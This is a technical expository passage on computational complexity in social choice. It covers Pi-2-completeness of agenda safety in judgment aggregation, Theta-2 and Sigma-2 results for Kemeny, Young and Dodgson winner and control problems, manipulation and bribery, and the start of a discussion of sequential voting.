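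A safe agenda has the median property. Suppose an agenda lacks this property, and let D be a minimally inconsistent subset of it with at least three formulas, including φ and ψ. With n judges, let (n − 1)/2 accept everything in D except φ, another (n − 1)/2 accept everything in D except ψ, and the last accept φ and ψ. Each judge accepts a proper subset of D, which is consistent, and can take the remaining judgments from an assignment that satisfies that subset. The formulas φ and ψ each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, and every other formula in D has at least n − 1. The majority therefore accepts all of D, which is inconsistent, so the agenda is not safe.

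Other similar rules do not avoid the problem. Nehring and Puppe proved that, for an agenda without the median property, a rule must be a dictatorship if it is always complete and consistent, treats all formulas alike, decides each one separately and never penalises a formula for gaining support. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) covers issues with more than two possible answers, including numerical ones, and proves that no rule for a "non-simple" problem can meet six conditions at once, among them equal treatment of individuals and a separate decision on each issue. "Simple" is also a common name for agendas with the median property.

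### Three assignments and a fourth

Every consistent judge's answers come from some truth assignment, and the proof above needs only three judges. An agenda is therefore safe exactly when

∀α₁ ∀α₂ ∀α₃ ∃β: β gives every formula in the agenda the value that at least two of α₁, α₂ and α₃ give it,

where all four are truth assignments. This puts safety in Pi-2. Unsafety is a Sigma-2 question: are there three judges whose majority view no assignment satisfies? The statement "there is an X such that no Y makes F true" should therefore correspond to an unsafe agenda.

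The inner quantifier disappears if the agenda includes all the variables it ranges over, as the court's agenda does. The majority's judgments on those variables leave only one candidate for β. One can check in polynomial time whether this candidate gives the compound formulas the values the majority chose, so deciding safety is in coNP.

*On the Computational Complexity of Non-dictatorial Aggregation* (Kirousis, Kolaitis and Livieratos, 2017) compares two versions of the problem. In one, people vote directly on variables, and a single formula, called an integrity constraint, states which combinations are allowed. Checking that a given simple rule never produces a disallowed combination is in coNP, because one can quickly check whether a combination satisfies the constraint. In the other version, which uses an agenda, the same check is in Pi-2, because testing whether a combination of answers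 is consistent requires solving a satisfiability problem. Translating agendas into constraints does not avoid this difficulty in general, because some agendas have no equivalent constraint of polynomial size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

A hard agenda must therefore contain formulas whose variables are not all up for a vote. In the reduction, these are the inner variables.

### One compound formula and two guards

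Let F be a formula with outer variables X and inner variables Y. The obvious agenda consists of the outer variables, F and all their negations. If some X leaves no Y that satisfies F, the corresponding outer literals are inconsistent with F, as intended. But this agenda can give the wrong answer in either direction:

- It may be unsafe when it should be safe. If F is (x₁ or y) and (x₂ or y), then y = 1 satisfies it for every X. But x₁ and x₂ together make F true whatever y is, so {x₁, x₂, not-F} is minimally inconsistent.
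- It may be safe when it should be unsafe. In the running formula, x = 1 makes F false for both values of y. The only minimally inconsistent set that results is {x, F}, and a pair cannot mislead a majority.

Endriss and colleagues add two guard variables, an outer variable a and an inner variable b, and replace F with

C = (F or a) and b.

The agenda consists of the outer variables x₁, …, xᵣ and a, the compound formula C, and all their negations. The judges do not vote on b or on the variables in Y.

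The paper reaches this agenda through an intermediate problem: given a formula G, does every choice of the outer variables leave room both to make G true and to make it false? The input comes with a promise that G is neither always true nor always false, and that it is not equivalent to a single literal. For C, making the formula false is always possible, by setting b = 0. Making it true is easy when a = 1, and when a = 0 it requires a Y that satisfies F. The answer for C is therefore "yes" exactly when every X has a Y that satisfies F. (If F is always true, C is equivalent to the literal b, which breaks the promise. The agenda still works, because b is not on it.)

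To see which subsets of the agenda are inconsistent, take one that contains no formula together with its own negation:

1. If it contains only outer literals, with or without not-C, it is consistent, because b = 0 makes C false.
2. If it contains C but not not-a, it is consistent, because a = b = 1 makes C true.
3. If it contains both C and not-a, it is consistent exactly when some assignment that agrees with its outer literals satisfies F.

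So if every X has a suitable Y, the only minimally inconsistent sets are pairs of a formula and its negation, and the agenda is safe. If some X has no suitable Y, its literals together with not-a and C form an inconsistent set. If F is satisfiable, a minimally inconsistent subset of this set must contain not-a, C and at least one literal of X, so it has at least three members and the agenda is unsafe.

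### The running formula in court

For F(x, y) = (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) and (not-x or y), the judges vote on x, a and C. When x = 1 and a = 0, C is false for every y and b, so the set {x, not-a, C} is inconsistent. Any two of its members are compatible: x and not-a clearly are, x and C both hold when a = b = 1, and not-a and C both hold when x = 0 and y = b = 1. The set is therefore minimally inconsistent, and the following judges produce it by majority vote.

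| | x | a | C | Assignment behind the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no | x = 1, a = 0, y = 0, b = 1 |
| Judge 2 | yes | yes | yes | x = 1, a = 1, y = 0, b = 1 |
| Judge 3 | no | no | yes | x = 0, a = 0, y = 1, b = 1 |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | none |

Of the eight ways to answer the three questions, only yes–no–yes is inconsistent. Each judge departs from it on a different question, so the majority answers yes–no–yes. Judge 3 can accept C while rejecting a because the reply y = 1 satisfies F when x = 0. No reply satisfies F when x = 1, so the majority view is impossible.

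Without its third clause, F would be true whenever x and y differ, so every x would have a y that makes F true. All eight combinations of answers would then be consistent, so majority voting could never produce an inconsistent one.

### Making every conflict large enough

One case remains. If F is unsatisfiable, not-a and C are inconsistent by themselves, and the agenda may have the median property although the statement about F calls for an unsafe agenda. What the construction has decided so far is a stricter property, that every inconsistent subset contains some formula and its own negation. (Single formulas that are contradictions do not count.)

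To get from there to the median property, Endriss and colleagues enlarge the agenda. For an agenda of m formulas, not counting negations, they make m copies with separate variables. In copy i, they replace the ith formula φ with "φ or p", where p is a new variable, and add p as a further formula. Rejecting p turns "φ or p" back into φ, so a conflict that involves φ gains a member. In the copy for C, {not-a, C} becomes {not-a, not-p, C or p}, which is large enough for majority judgments to be inconsistent. The conflict between a formula and its negation does not grow, because the copy contains the negation of "φ or p" but not that of φ, so a safe agenda stays safe. The agenda for the running formula would grow from three formulas to 12, not counting negations.

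For agendas of this form, adding a second outer guard, a′, would also work. If C = (F or a or a′) and b, every conflict involving C must also include not-a and not-a′, so it has at least three members.

### Rules other than majority

The stricter property matters because it determines whether an agenda is safe for a whole class of rules. For example, a user of a voting platform might know only that its rule treats all judges alike and still want a guarantee of consistency. Endriss and colleagues characterise safety for several classes. The rules in the last two rows of the table also accept exactly one of each formula and its negation, and every formula that all judges accept.

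| Rules | The agenda is safe for all of them when every inconsistent subset contains … |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | an inconsistent subset of at most two formulas |
| Quota rules that require more than n − n/k of the n judges | an inconsistent subset of at most k formulas |
| Rules that treat all judges alike and all formulas alike | two formulas that are logically equivalent to each other's negations, or one contradiction |
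| Rules that treat all judges alike and decide each formula separately | a formula and its own negation, or one contradiction |

Checking any of these properties is Pi-2-complete. Franz Dietrich and Christian List's quota result generalises the fact that any two majorities overlap. If more than n − n/k judges accept each of k formulas, fewer than n/k reject any one of them. Fewer than n judges therefore reject at least one, so some judge accepts all k. In the contract case, where k = 3, the rule would require all three judges to agree. The drawback is that the group may accept neither a proposition nor its negation.

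The wider classes need stricter agendas because they include rules that can give inconsistent results even when the agenda has the median property. One such rule, which treats all judges alike and all formulas alike, accepts a formula when an odd number of judges accept it. Suppose the agenda consists of p, "p and q" and their negations, which has the median property. One judge accepts both formulas, another accepts only p, and the third rejects both. The rule rejects p, which two judges accept, but accepts "p and q", which one judge accepts, so its result is inconsistent. Majority voting would have consistently accepted p and rejected "p and q".

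A designer who is free to choose the rule needs to know instead whether any acceptable rule exists. Kirousis and colleagues look for a rule that decides each issue separately, gives each issue an answer that some voter gave, and has no dictator. If the input lists all allowed combinations of answers, an algorithm can find such a rule or show that none exists in polynomial time. If an integrity constraint describes the allowed combinations, the problem is coNP-hard and belongs to both Sigma-2 and Pi-2, so it cannot be complete for either class unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. For agendas, the best known upper bound is Delta-3, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a Sigma-2 oracle, and the best known lower bound is coNP-hardness.

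*Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains* (2019) describes forms of constraint that guarantee such a rule and that an algorithm can recognise in linear time. This does not conflict with the coNP-hardness, because a constraint may be equivalent to one of these forms without being written in it.

### Which restrictions make the check easier

Real agendas may have structure that the worst case lacks. Endriss, de Haan and Szeider (2015), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Agenda Safety in Judgment Aggregation*, study which kinds of structure let an algorithm hand the problem for majority voting to a SAT solver, a program that decides satisfiability. In general, no polynomial-time algorithm that calls such a solver can decide safety unless the hierarchy collapses. The aim is therefore an algorithm whose running time is f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the length of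 the input, k measures the structure and the exponent c does not depend on k. Several of their results use treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. (A tree has treewidth 1.)

| What is small | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of each formula, and number of times each variable occurs | still Pi-2-complete when both are constant |
| Number of formulas, k | 2^O(k) solver calls are enough |
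| Treewidth when variables in the same formula are linked | efficient without a solver |
| Treewidth when variables in the same clause are linked, or each variable is linked to its clauses | one solver call is enough |
| Treewidth when each variable is linked to the formulas that contain it | still Pi-2-complete for treewidth 1 |
| Size k of the inconsistent sets to be examined | probably no compact SAT encoding |

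Short formulas do not help because one can split F into its clauses. The agenda then contains the outer variables and, for each clause, a formula that joins it by "and" to a new variable of its own. The new variables do the work of b, since they allow a judge to reject any clause. The guard a is unnecessary, because when every clause has at least two literals, no pair of clauses or outer literals is inconsistent except a literal and its negation. For the running formula, with the new variables z₁, z₂ and z₃ all true, these three judges are enough:

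| | x | (x or y) and z₁ | (not-x or not-y) and z₂ | (not-x or y) and z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: x = 1, y = 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2: x = 1, y = 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 3: x = 0, y = 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The majority accepts x = 1 and all the clauses, but no y satisfies them together. Each formula is tiny, and the conflict appears only when several are combined. The problem is hard even when every formula in the agenda, or its negation, is an "and" of two-literal clauses with at most one unnegated variable each, although such formulas are very easy to satisfy one at a time.

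An agenda with few formulas is easier to check, however long the formulas are. The algorithm goes through every set of three or more formulas that does not contain both a formula and its negation. For each set, it uses the solver to check whether the whole set is satisfiable and whether every pair in it is. It can test all the pairs in one call by giving each pair its own copy of the variables. The agenda is unsafe if some set is unsatisfiable while all its pairs are satisfiable. Ten propositions give 58,848 such sets to check, so the method suits small agendas. Endriss, de Haan and Szeider prove that the number of calls must grow at least in proportion to log k unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This lower bound is far below the number of calls the algorithm makes.

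Treewidth helps if it captures the structure inside the formulas. If the graph linking variables that share a clause is tree-like, an algorithm can test any set of formulas for consistency without a solver. A single solver call can then search for a minimally inconsistent set of three or more formulas. If the graph instead links variables that share a formula, low treewidth also limits the number of variables per formula, and the whole problem can be solved efficiently. An agenda for a court case might have this structure if its propositions fall into groups, one for each of the plaintiff's claims, and the claims support one another in a tree.

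A graph that links variables only to whole formulas shows too little of an agenda's structure. In the agenda with the guards, C is linked to all the variables, and each outer variable is also linked to the formula that consists of it alone. This graph is a tree, but it omits the structure inside C, where all the difficulty lies.

Conflicts may be small in practice, in which case it is enough to examine inconsistent sets of some limited size k. In hedonic games, a fixed limit on the size of blocking groups brings core existence down to NP. Here, for fixed k, there are at most about nᵏ sets to examine, so the problem can be translated into satisfiability, but the size of the translation grows with k in the exponent. Endriss, de Haan and Szeider prove that the problem is as hard as deciding whether, for every choice of exactly k outer variables to set to true, some Y satisfies a given formula.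 Nobody has found a SAT encoding for that problem that keeps k out of the exponent, and researchers in parameterized complexity consider one unlikely.

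## Changing who votes or stands in Kemeny, Young and Dodgson elections

When an election has few candidates, an algorithm can quickly check whether one of them beats or ties with each of the others. If none does, some voting rules pick whoever comes closest to an undisputed victory, and measuring closeness can be hard even when the input lists every candidate and every vote. Someone who can change the list of voters or candidates before the count faces an even harder problem, because each possible change requires a new measurement.

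### Three rules based on the smallest change

Under the Kemeny rule, the total for a ranking of all the candidates is the number of times a voter disagrees with it about the order of a pair of candidates. A ranking with the smallest total is a Kemeny consensus, and a candidate wins if it is first in some consensus.

The Young rule scores a candidate by the smallest number of voters whose removal makes it a weak Condorcet winner. The Dodgson rule, which Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876, scores a candidate by the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring candidates in the votes that makes it beat every other candidate. The lowest score wins under both rules.

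*Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2021) gives an example in which three voters rank four candidates as a > b > c > d, c > a > d > b and b > c > d > a. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to a, and all three to d, so every candidate loses to at least one other.

| Candidate | Smallest Kemeny total with the candidate first | Voters to remove (Young) | Swaps needed (Dodgson) |
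|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Candidates a, b and c tie under all three rules. If c withdraws, a beats both remaining rivals and is the only winner under each rule. Someone who supports a and controls the list of candidates therefore has a reason to keep c off the ballot.

### Comparing two minimum scores

Deciding whether some ranking has a Kemeny total of at most t is in NP, since the ranking itself is the proof. Deciding whether a particular candidate wins requires comparing the smallest total of any ranking with the smallest total of a ranking that puts this candidate first. The candidate wins exactly when the two are equal. An algorithm can find both totals with one round of parallel queries to an NP oracle. With n voters and m candidates, the total is at most n·m(m − 1)/2, so the algorithm can ask about every possible value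 of t at once, with and without the condition on first place. For Young and Dodgson elections, the algorithm finds and compares the candidates' scores in the same way. All three winner problems are therefore in Theta-2.

Deciding whether a given candidate wins a Kemeny, Young or Dodgson election is Theta-2-complete. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe proved this for Dodgson's rule in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*; before that, the problem was known only to be NP-hard. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved it for Kemeny's rule, and Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel proved it for Young's.

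Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proves that the Kemeny winner problem is Theta-2-complete even for three voters, and even if every pair of candidates splits them two to one. The problem is easy with two voters, because both of their rankings are consensuses. It had been open for 25 years whether even computing the smallest total is hard for three voters. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, independently proved that it is, using a reduction that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found and Peters then simplified, partly with other AI help.

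### Electoral control and its upper bound

Electoral control means changing the structure of an election to change its result. Adding spoiler candidates is a familiar real-life example. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick introduced the subject in 1992. In their model, a chair who knows all the votes may add or delete a limited number of candidates or voters to make a favourite win. In later "destructive" versions, the chair wants to stop someone from winning. The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) also covers control in fair allocation, matching and cooperative games.

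For voting rules with an efficient winner test, control is in NP, because the chair's change is a short proof that anyone can check. With the three rules above, checking is itself Theta-2-complete. An algorithm can guess the change and then ask an oracle for Theta-2 whether the favourite wins, so control belongs to "NP with a Theta-2 oracle". This class is just Sigma-2:

NP^NP ⊆ NP^(Theta-2) ⊆ NP^(P^NP) = NP^NP.

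The first inclusion holds because Theta-2 contains NP. For the rest, the algorithm can replace each call to the Theta-2 oracle by doing the polynomial-time computation itself and sending the NP queries to an NP oracle. For Kemeny elections, the bound also follows directly from the quantifiers. The chair succeeds if, after some permitted change, some ranking with the favourite first has a total at least as large as that of every other ranking.

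For years, the known lower bound for control was only Theta-2-hardness. *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* records this bound for all three rules, and it holds because control is the same as the winner problem when the chair may change nothing. In *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems*, Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues (2018) raised the lower bound to match the upper bound in many cases, giving the first natural Sigma-2-completeness results about elections.

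### A graph with deletable vertices

Their main tool is a graph problem. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that contains at least one end of every edge. The input is a graph, a list of deletable vertices, a limit on deletions and a special vertex s. The task is to decide whether deleting some of the listed vertices, within the limit, can leave a graph in which s belongs to a minimum vertex cover.

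The problem is in Sigma-2, since an algorithm can guess the deletions and a cover containing s, then use an NP oracle to check that no cover is smaller. To prove hardness, Fitzsimmons and colleagues start from ∃X ∀Y not-F(X, Y), where F has n outer variables, n inner variables and m clauses with three entries each. They extend Richard Karp's 1972 reduction from satisfiability to vertex cover as follows:

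1. Each variable has two vertices, one for the variable and one for its negation, with an edge between them.
2. Each clause has four vertices, with an edge between any two. Three stand for the clause's entries, and the fourth is a spare.
3. An edge joins each entry vertex to the vertex of its literal.
4. An edge joins each spare vertex to s.

Only the vertices for outer literals can be deleted, and at most n of them. Deleting the vertex for x sets x = 1, and deleting the vertex for not-x sets x = 0.

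Suppose the chair deletes exactly one vertex from each outer pair. A vertex cover still needs at least one vertex from each inner pair and at least three of the four vertices for each clause, so it has at least n + 3m vertices. A cover of exactly this size contains neither s nor any remaining outer literal. It must therefore contain every spare to cover the edges between the spares and s. The vertex it leaves out in each clause is then an entry, and that entry's literal must be either a deleted outer literal or an inner literal in the cover, since otherwise the edge between them would be uncovered. The deleted outer literals and the inner literals in the cover thus form an assignment that satisfies F. Conversely, any satisfying assignment that agrees with the deletions gives a cover of this size, which leaves out one entry per clause whose literal is true.

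If no Y satisfies F, the minimum rises to n + 3m + 1. One cover of that size consists of s, all the entries and one vertex from each inner pair, with no spares. So s belongs to a minimum cover exactly when the chosen values of X make F unsatisfiable.

### Seventeen vertices for the running formula

Repeating some literals gives each clause of F(x, y) three entries, so the formula becomes (x or x or y) and (not-x or not-y or not-y) and (not-x or y or y). The graph then has 17 vertices (four for the variables, twelve for the clauses, and s) and 32 edges.

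If the chair deletes x, the cover can omit one of the first clause's x entries. It can omit an entry of the second clause only if it contains not-y, and an entry of the third only if it contains y. A cover of ten vertices can contain only one of y and not-y. The minimum is therefore 11, and s, y and the nine entries form a cover of that size.

If the chair deletes not-x instead, the cover can omit the not-x entries in the second and third clauses, and including y lets it omit the y entry in the first. This gives a cover of size ten: y, the three spares and two entries from each clause. Every cover that contains s is larger.

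The chair might also delete nothing or, in a formula with more outer variables, use two deletions on the same pair. The last row of the table shows what the second case would look like if the limit of one deletion were lifted.

| Vertices deleted | Value of x | Size of a minimum cover | Does one contain s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 11 | yes |
| not-x | 0 | 10 | no |
| neither | the opponent chooses | 11 | no |
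| both | both literals count as true | 10 | no |

If the chair deletes neither the vertex for x nor the one for not-x, every cover must include one of them to cover the edge between them, and a minimum cover can use whichever literal helps satisfy F. If the chair deletes both, a cover can leave out any entry for x or not-x. Either mistake helps the opponent, so neither lets the chair succeed when the quantified formula is false.

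The general proof makes this precise by counting vertices. Let u be the number of outer pairs that remain intact. Every cover of the remaining graph has at least u + n + 3m vertices, and a cover of exactly that size cannot contain s. Choose values for X that match the deletions wherever exactly one vertex of a pair was deleted, and any values elsewhere. If some Y satisfied F together with these values, the original graph would have a cover of 2n + 3m vertices representing the assignment. The deletions would remove exactly one of its vertices from each of the n − u pairs they touch, leaving a cover of size u + n + 3m, the minimum possible. So if s belongs to a minimum cover, no such Y exists, and the quantified formula is true.

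Fitzsimmons and colleagues handle the version in which the chair adds vertices by attaching an optional new vertex to each outer literal with a single edge. If the chair adds the vertex attached to x, the cover must contain either x or the new vertex. Choosing x is never worse, so the addition sets x = 1. Hardness for deletions alone would have followed from an older problem of Vladislav Rutenburg's, which asks whether deleting k vertices can destroy every clique of a given size. That problem has no useful counterpart for additions, because adding nothing is the best way to avoid cliques.

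### From the graph to the ballots

The next step is the feedback arc set problem. A feedback arc set of a directed graph is a set of arcs (directed edges) whose removal leaves no cycle. Karp's reduction replaces each vertex v with an arc from v to a new vertex v′, and each edge between v and w with arcs from v′ to w and from w′ to v. The edge becomes the cycle v → v′ → w → w′ → v. Choosing v for the vertex cover corresponds to removing the arc v → v′, which breaks every cycle through v. Deleting v itself leaves v′ with no incoming arc, so v′ can't be on a cycle.

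David McGarvey's construction from 1953 then turns this directed graph into an election. Each vertex becomes a candidate, and each arc becomes two voters. For the arc v → w, one voter ranks v first, w second and then the others in a fixed order. The second voter ranks the others in the reverse order, followed by v and w. Both prefer v to w, and their preferences on every other pair cancel out.

The total for a ranking is then a constant plus two for every arc that points from a lower-ranked to a higher-ranked candidate. Those arcs form a feedback arc set, and a Kemeny consensus corresponds to a smallest one. The chair's favourite, s′, has only one incoming arc, which comes from s. Some consensus therefore puts s′ first exactly when some minimum feedback arc set contains this arc, which means that s is in a minimum vertex cover.

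The election for the running formula has 34 candidates and 162 voters. The chair may delete either candidate x or candidate not-x. Deleting x makes s′ a winner, but deleting not-x does not.

Each step of the chain already existed at two lower levels:

| Level | Vertex covers | Feedback arc sets | Kemeny elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | Is there a cover of at most k vertices? | Is there a set of at most k arcs? | Is there a ranking with a total of at most k? |
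| Theta-2 | Does a minimum cover contain s? | Does a minimum set contain all arcs into a given vertex? | Is p a winner? |
| Sigma-2 | Can a few deletions make this true? | Can a few deletions make this true? | Can the chair make p a winner by deleting a few candidates? |

Unlike a fresh reduction from formulas, this approach needs a difficult proof at the new level only for the first column. A reduction from vertex covers need not encode assignments, or rule out outcomes that match none, because the proof for the graph problem already does so. Fitzsimmons and colleagues reuse the version with added vertices for adding candidates to Kemeny elections. *Vertex Cover Interdiction in Bipartite Graphs* (2026) places another two-player vertex-cover problem at the same level, and *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) gives a general framework for lifting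 NP-completeness proofs.

Candidate deletion remains Sigma-2-complete with only four voters. The proof puts an extra candidate in the middle of every arc, so that four rankings are enough to produce the required majorities. Deleting voters, however, is only Theta-2-complete with so few voters, because the chair has only a few possible deletions to choose from and the problem no longer needs the outer quantifier.

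### Young and Dodgson elections

For Young elections, the starting point is an independent set, the complement of a vertex cover. The question is whether deleting at most k vertices can bring s into a largest independent set. The election has a candidate for every edge and three others, p, q and a:

- Each vertex has a voter who ranks the edges at that vertex first, then a, then q. Next comes p, except that the voters for neighbours of s put p last.
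- One more voter ranks p first, q second and a last.
- A large reserve of voters ranks p, q and a at the bottom, in that order.

Suppose q is a weak Condorcet winner in a group of voters that contains r vertex voters. The vertex voters all prefer a to q, so at least r others must balance them. These are the single voter and at least r − 1 reserve voters, and the reserve voters prefer every edge to q. If two of the vertex voters shared an edge, that edge would beat q, so their vertices form an independent set. The largest such group has exactly twice as many voters as a largest independent set has vertices. For p, the corresponding number is twice the size of a largest independent set containing s, because the voters for the neighbours of s cannot help p. Removing a vertex voter deletes the vertex, and p's number then equals q's exactly when s is in a largest independent set. A further adjustment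 keeps the other candidates from winning. The same construction works for adding voters.

Dodgson's rule did not fit this scheme. Earlier hardness proofs for Dodgson scores reduced from problems about covering or matching triples. One of these problems has a Sigma-2-complete version, but it does not reduce easily to control, so Fitzsimmons and colleagues reduce directly from quantified formulas.

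Their gadget makes satisfiability visible in the number of swaps that a candidate q needs. Every entry of a clause is a candidate, and so is every clause and every variable. q needs one extra vote over each of them, so any swap that does not gain a needed vote is a waste. Each variable has two votes in which q can overtake its candidate, one for each literal:

variable > all entries with that literal > q.

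When q moves to the top of one of these votes, it overtakes all the entries with that literal, which then count as false. It overtakes the true entries elsewhere, each in a vote of the form

clause > entry > q,

where one more swap also takes it past the clause. So q can avoid waste exactly when every clause has a true entry.

For control, candidates for the outer literals replace the corresponding entries. If the chair deletes the candidate for x, q is directly behind each clause that contains x and can overtake it with one swap. The winner then depends on the scores of three candidates, d, p and q. Candidate d always needs T swaps. The chair's favourite, p, needs T if the chair has deleted at least one candidate from every outer pair, and more otherwise. Candidate q needs T − 1 if the deleted literals leave some Y that satisfies F, and at least T otherwise. So p wins only if the chair deletes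 at least one candidate from every outer pair and no Y then satisfies F.

In this version the chair may delete any number of outer-literal candidates. Not adding a candidate has the same effect as deleting it, so the proof also covers adding candidates. If the chair may delete any candidate, the construction needs many copies of the auxiliary candidates to make other deletions useless.

### Which cases remain open

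Fitzsimmons and colleagues conjecture that every standard form of control is Sigma-2-complete for the three rules. The table shows what they proved about control aimed at making a preferred candidate win.

| Rule | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates | Adding voters | Deleting voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | complete | complete if only certain candidates are deletable | complete if votes may omit candidates | open |
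| Young | open | open | complete | complete |
| Dodgson | complete | complete | open | open |

The approach is hard to apply to voter control under Kemeny's rule because each arc takes two full rankings, and the chair could add or delete just one of them. If voters may leave candidates out, a single vote "v > w" represents the arc, which removes the difficulty. The case where voters must rank every candidate was still open in 2021, according to Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra. *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation* (Jain and Thakur, 2026) still lists as open the problem of deleting votes to make a candidate win.

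Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that a related problem is Sigma-2-complete: deciding whether the chair can delete candidates so that a particular ranking, restricted to those who remain, becomes a Kemeny consensus. They conjecture the same for deleting voters. Jain and Thakur's overview lists this as proved but cites only the conjecture. The obvious strategy of deleting the voters who disagree most with the chair's ranking can fail. Suppose three voters choose a > b > c, one chooses a > c > b and one chooses c > b > a, and the chair wants to make a > c > b a consensus by deleting one voter. Deleting the c > b > a voter, who disagrees most, leaves a majority of three to one for b over c. Deleting one of the a > b > c voters instead leaves b and c tied, which makes a > c > b a consensus.

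The problem is hard partly because the target ranking must do at least as well as every other ranking. Jain and Thakur remove this "for every" condition by requiring only that the target's total number of disagreements with the votes fall to k or below. They give polynomial-time algorithms for this version, covering vote deletion and two kinds of bribery, in which someone pays voters to change their rankings.

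### Manipulation and bribery

In manipulation, the electorate stays the same but some voters misreport their preferences. If they want a ranking X to be a Kemeny consensus, their best strategy is for all of them to vote X. When a manipulator switches from another vote to X, X's total distance from the votes falls by the distance between the two votes, and by the triangle inequality no other ranking's total can fall by more. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conclude that deciding whether such manipulators can succeed is no harder than recognising a consensus, which they prove is coNP-complete.

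If the manipulators want a candidate to win, they must also decide which ranking with that candidate on top to promote. This restores the outer quantifier, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conjecture that the problem is Sigma-2-complete. They prove this for a weighted variant of the Slater rule, where one manipulator is enough for hardness. The Slater rule counts a ranking's disagreements with the majority on each pair of candidates and ignores the size of the majority. In the variant, candidates have weights, and a disagreement about two candidates counts in proportion to both weights. Lampis (2021) shows in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* that the ordinary Slater winner problem is Theta-2-complete.

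The reduction fixes most majorities at a margin of two votes, which a single manipulator cannot overturn. Each outer variable has one tied pair of candidates, and the manipulator sets the variable by ranking the pair. The best Slater rankings then correspond to assignments that satisfy as many clauses as possible. To link these assignments to the winner, the proof duplicates each clause of F, adds a new variable z as a disjunct to every resulting clause, and appends the clause not-z. The manipulator's favourite wins if z is true in some best assignment.

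For the running formula, this gives seven clauses. Setting z = 1 always satisfies six of them. If the manipulator sets x = 1, the best assignment with z = 0 satisfies only five, because one clause of F and its duplicate must fail. The favourite then wins. If the manipulator sets x = 0, then y = 1 and z = 0 satisfy all seven, and the favourite loses. The proof does not carry over to Kemeny's rule, because even one vote changes the margin on every pair.

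More is known about the Kemeny procedure for judgments, which picks a consistent view with the fewest disagreements. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan, 2016) proves that all three kinds of interference are Sigma-2-complete. A manipulator misreports an opinion, a briber dictates the opinions of several people, and a controller adds or removes issues. The results hold whether the attacker wants certain conclusions accepted or an outcome closer to a preferred view, with some issues mattering more than others. They do not settle the corresponding questions for elections, because judgment problems may include arbitrary logical formulas, which give a reduction much more freedom than a set of rankings does.

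### Hardness as protection against attack

Researchers often present such results as good news. Theorems such as Gibbard and Satterthwaite's imply that, under broad conditions, no voting rule can prevent all successful manipulation, but a rule might still make a successful manipulation too laborious to find. Sigma-2-completeness looks like especially strong protection, because an attacker who guessed the right move would still have to solve an NP-hard problem to confirm that it works.

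De Haan states both this argument and the main objection to it, which is that completeness concerns the worst case. No fast algorithm handles every election unless P = NP, but the elections a chair faces in practice may be easy.

Madarasi's results on large majorities provide an example. If more than two thirds of the voters agree on the order of every pair of candidates, the majority preferences contain no cycle, and the ranking they form is the only Kemeny consensus. Deleting candidates doesn't change the majorities between those that remain, so the chair must delete every candidate ranked above p to make p win. Solving the problem therefore only requires counting these candidates. If majorities of exactly two thirds are also allowed, the winner problem is Theta-2-complete again.

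Small electorates can also weaken this protection. Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014) show in *Elections with Few Voters* that control by adding or deleting candidates can become easy under some common rules when there are few voters, but under Kemeny's rule it is Sigma-2-hard even with four voters.

A further weakness is that an attacker can take any software that computes the winners of an honest election, which the organisers need anyway, and use it to test possible changes one at a time. If the chair may delete at most two of the favourite's 19 rivals, there are 191 options (one with no deletion, 19 with one and 171 with two), so planning the attack takes at most 191 times as long as an honest count. Hardness at the second level protects an election only when there are too many options to try them all. Fitzsimmons and colleagues tested a general-purpose solver on 215 candidate-adding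 problems built from real elections, and it solved 114 within their limits on time and memory.

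## Voting in sequence: one more alternation for each strategic voter

The chairs and manipulators in the last section knew every vote before they acted. In a roll call, people vote one at a time, so a strategic voter must vote without knowing the later votes. If several strategic voters are spread through the roll call, expressing what they can achieve may take many quantifiers. Sequential voting gives a completeness result for every level, whereas the results so far have gone no higher than the second, except for max voting over CP-nets, which reaches the third.

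In the model of Hemaspaandra and colleagues, a coalition of manipulators shares one ranking of the candidates and a cut-off candidate d. The voting order and the coalition's membership are known. When a member votes, they see all the votes cast so far but know nothing about how the remaining outsiders will vote. The problem is to decide whether the member can cast a vote that, with the help of later members, guarantees that the winners include d or someone the coalition prefers to d. Suppose the coalition ranks Alice over Ted over Carol over Bob. If some vote ensures that Alice or Ted wins, but no vote ensures that Alice does, the answer is "yes" for d = Ted and "no" for d = Alice.

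Ordinary manipulation is the special case in which only coalition members have yet to vote. If outsiders vote between coalition members, later members can adapt to the votes they see, so the coalition needs a strategy rather than a fixed list of ballots.

### Counting the blocks

Suppose k coalition members remain, starting with the current voter. Let u₁, …, uₖ be their votes, and let wᵢ be all the outsiders' votes between member i and the next member, or the end of the election. The coalition can guarantee its goal if

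∃u₁ ∀w₁ ∃u₂ ∀w₂ … ∃uₖ ∀wₖ: d or a better candidate is among the winners.

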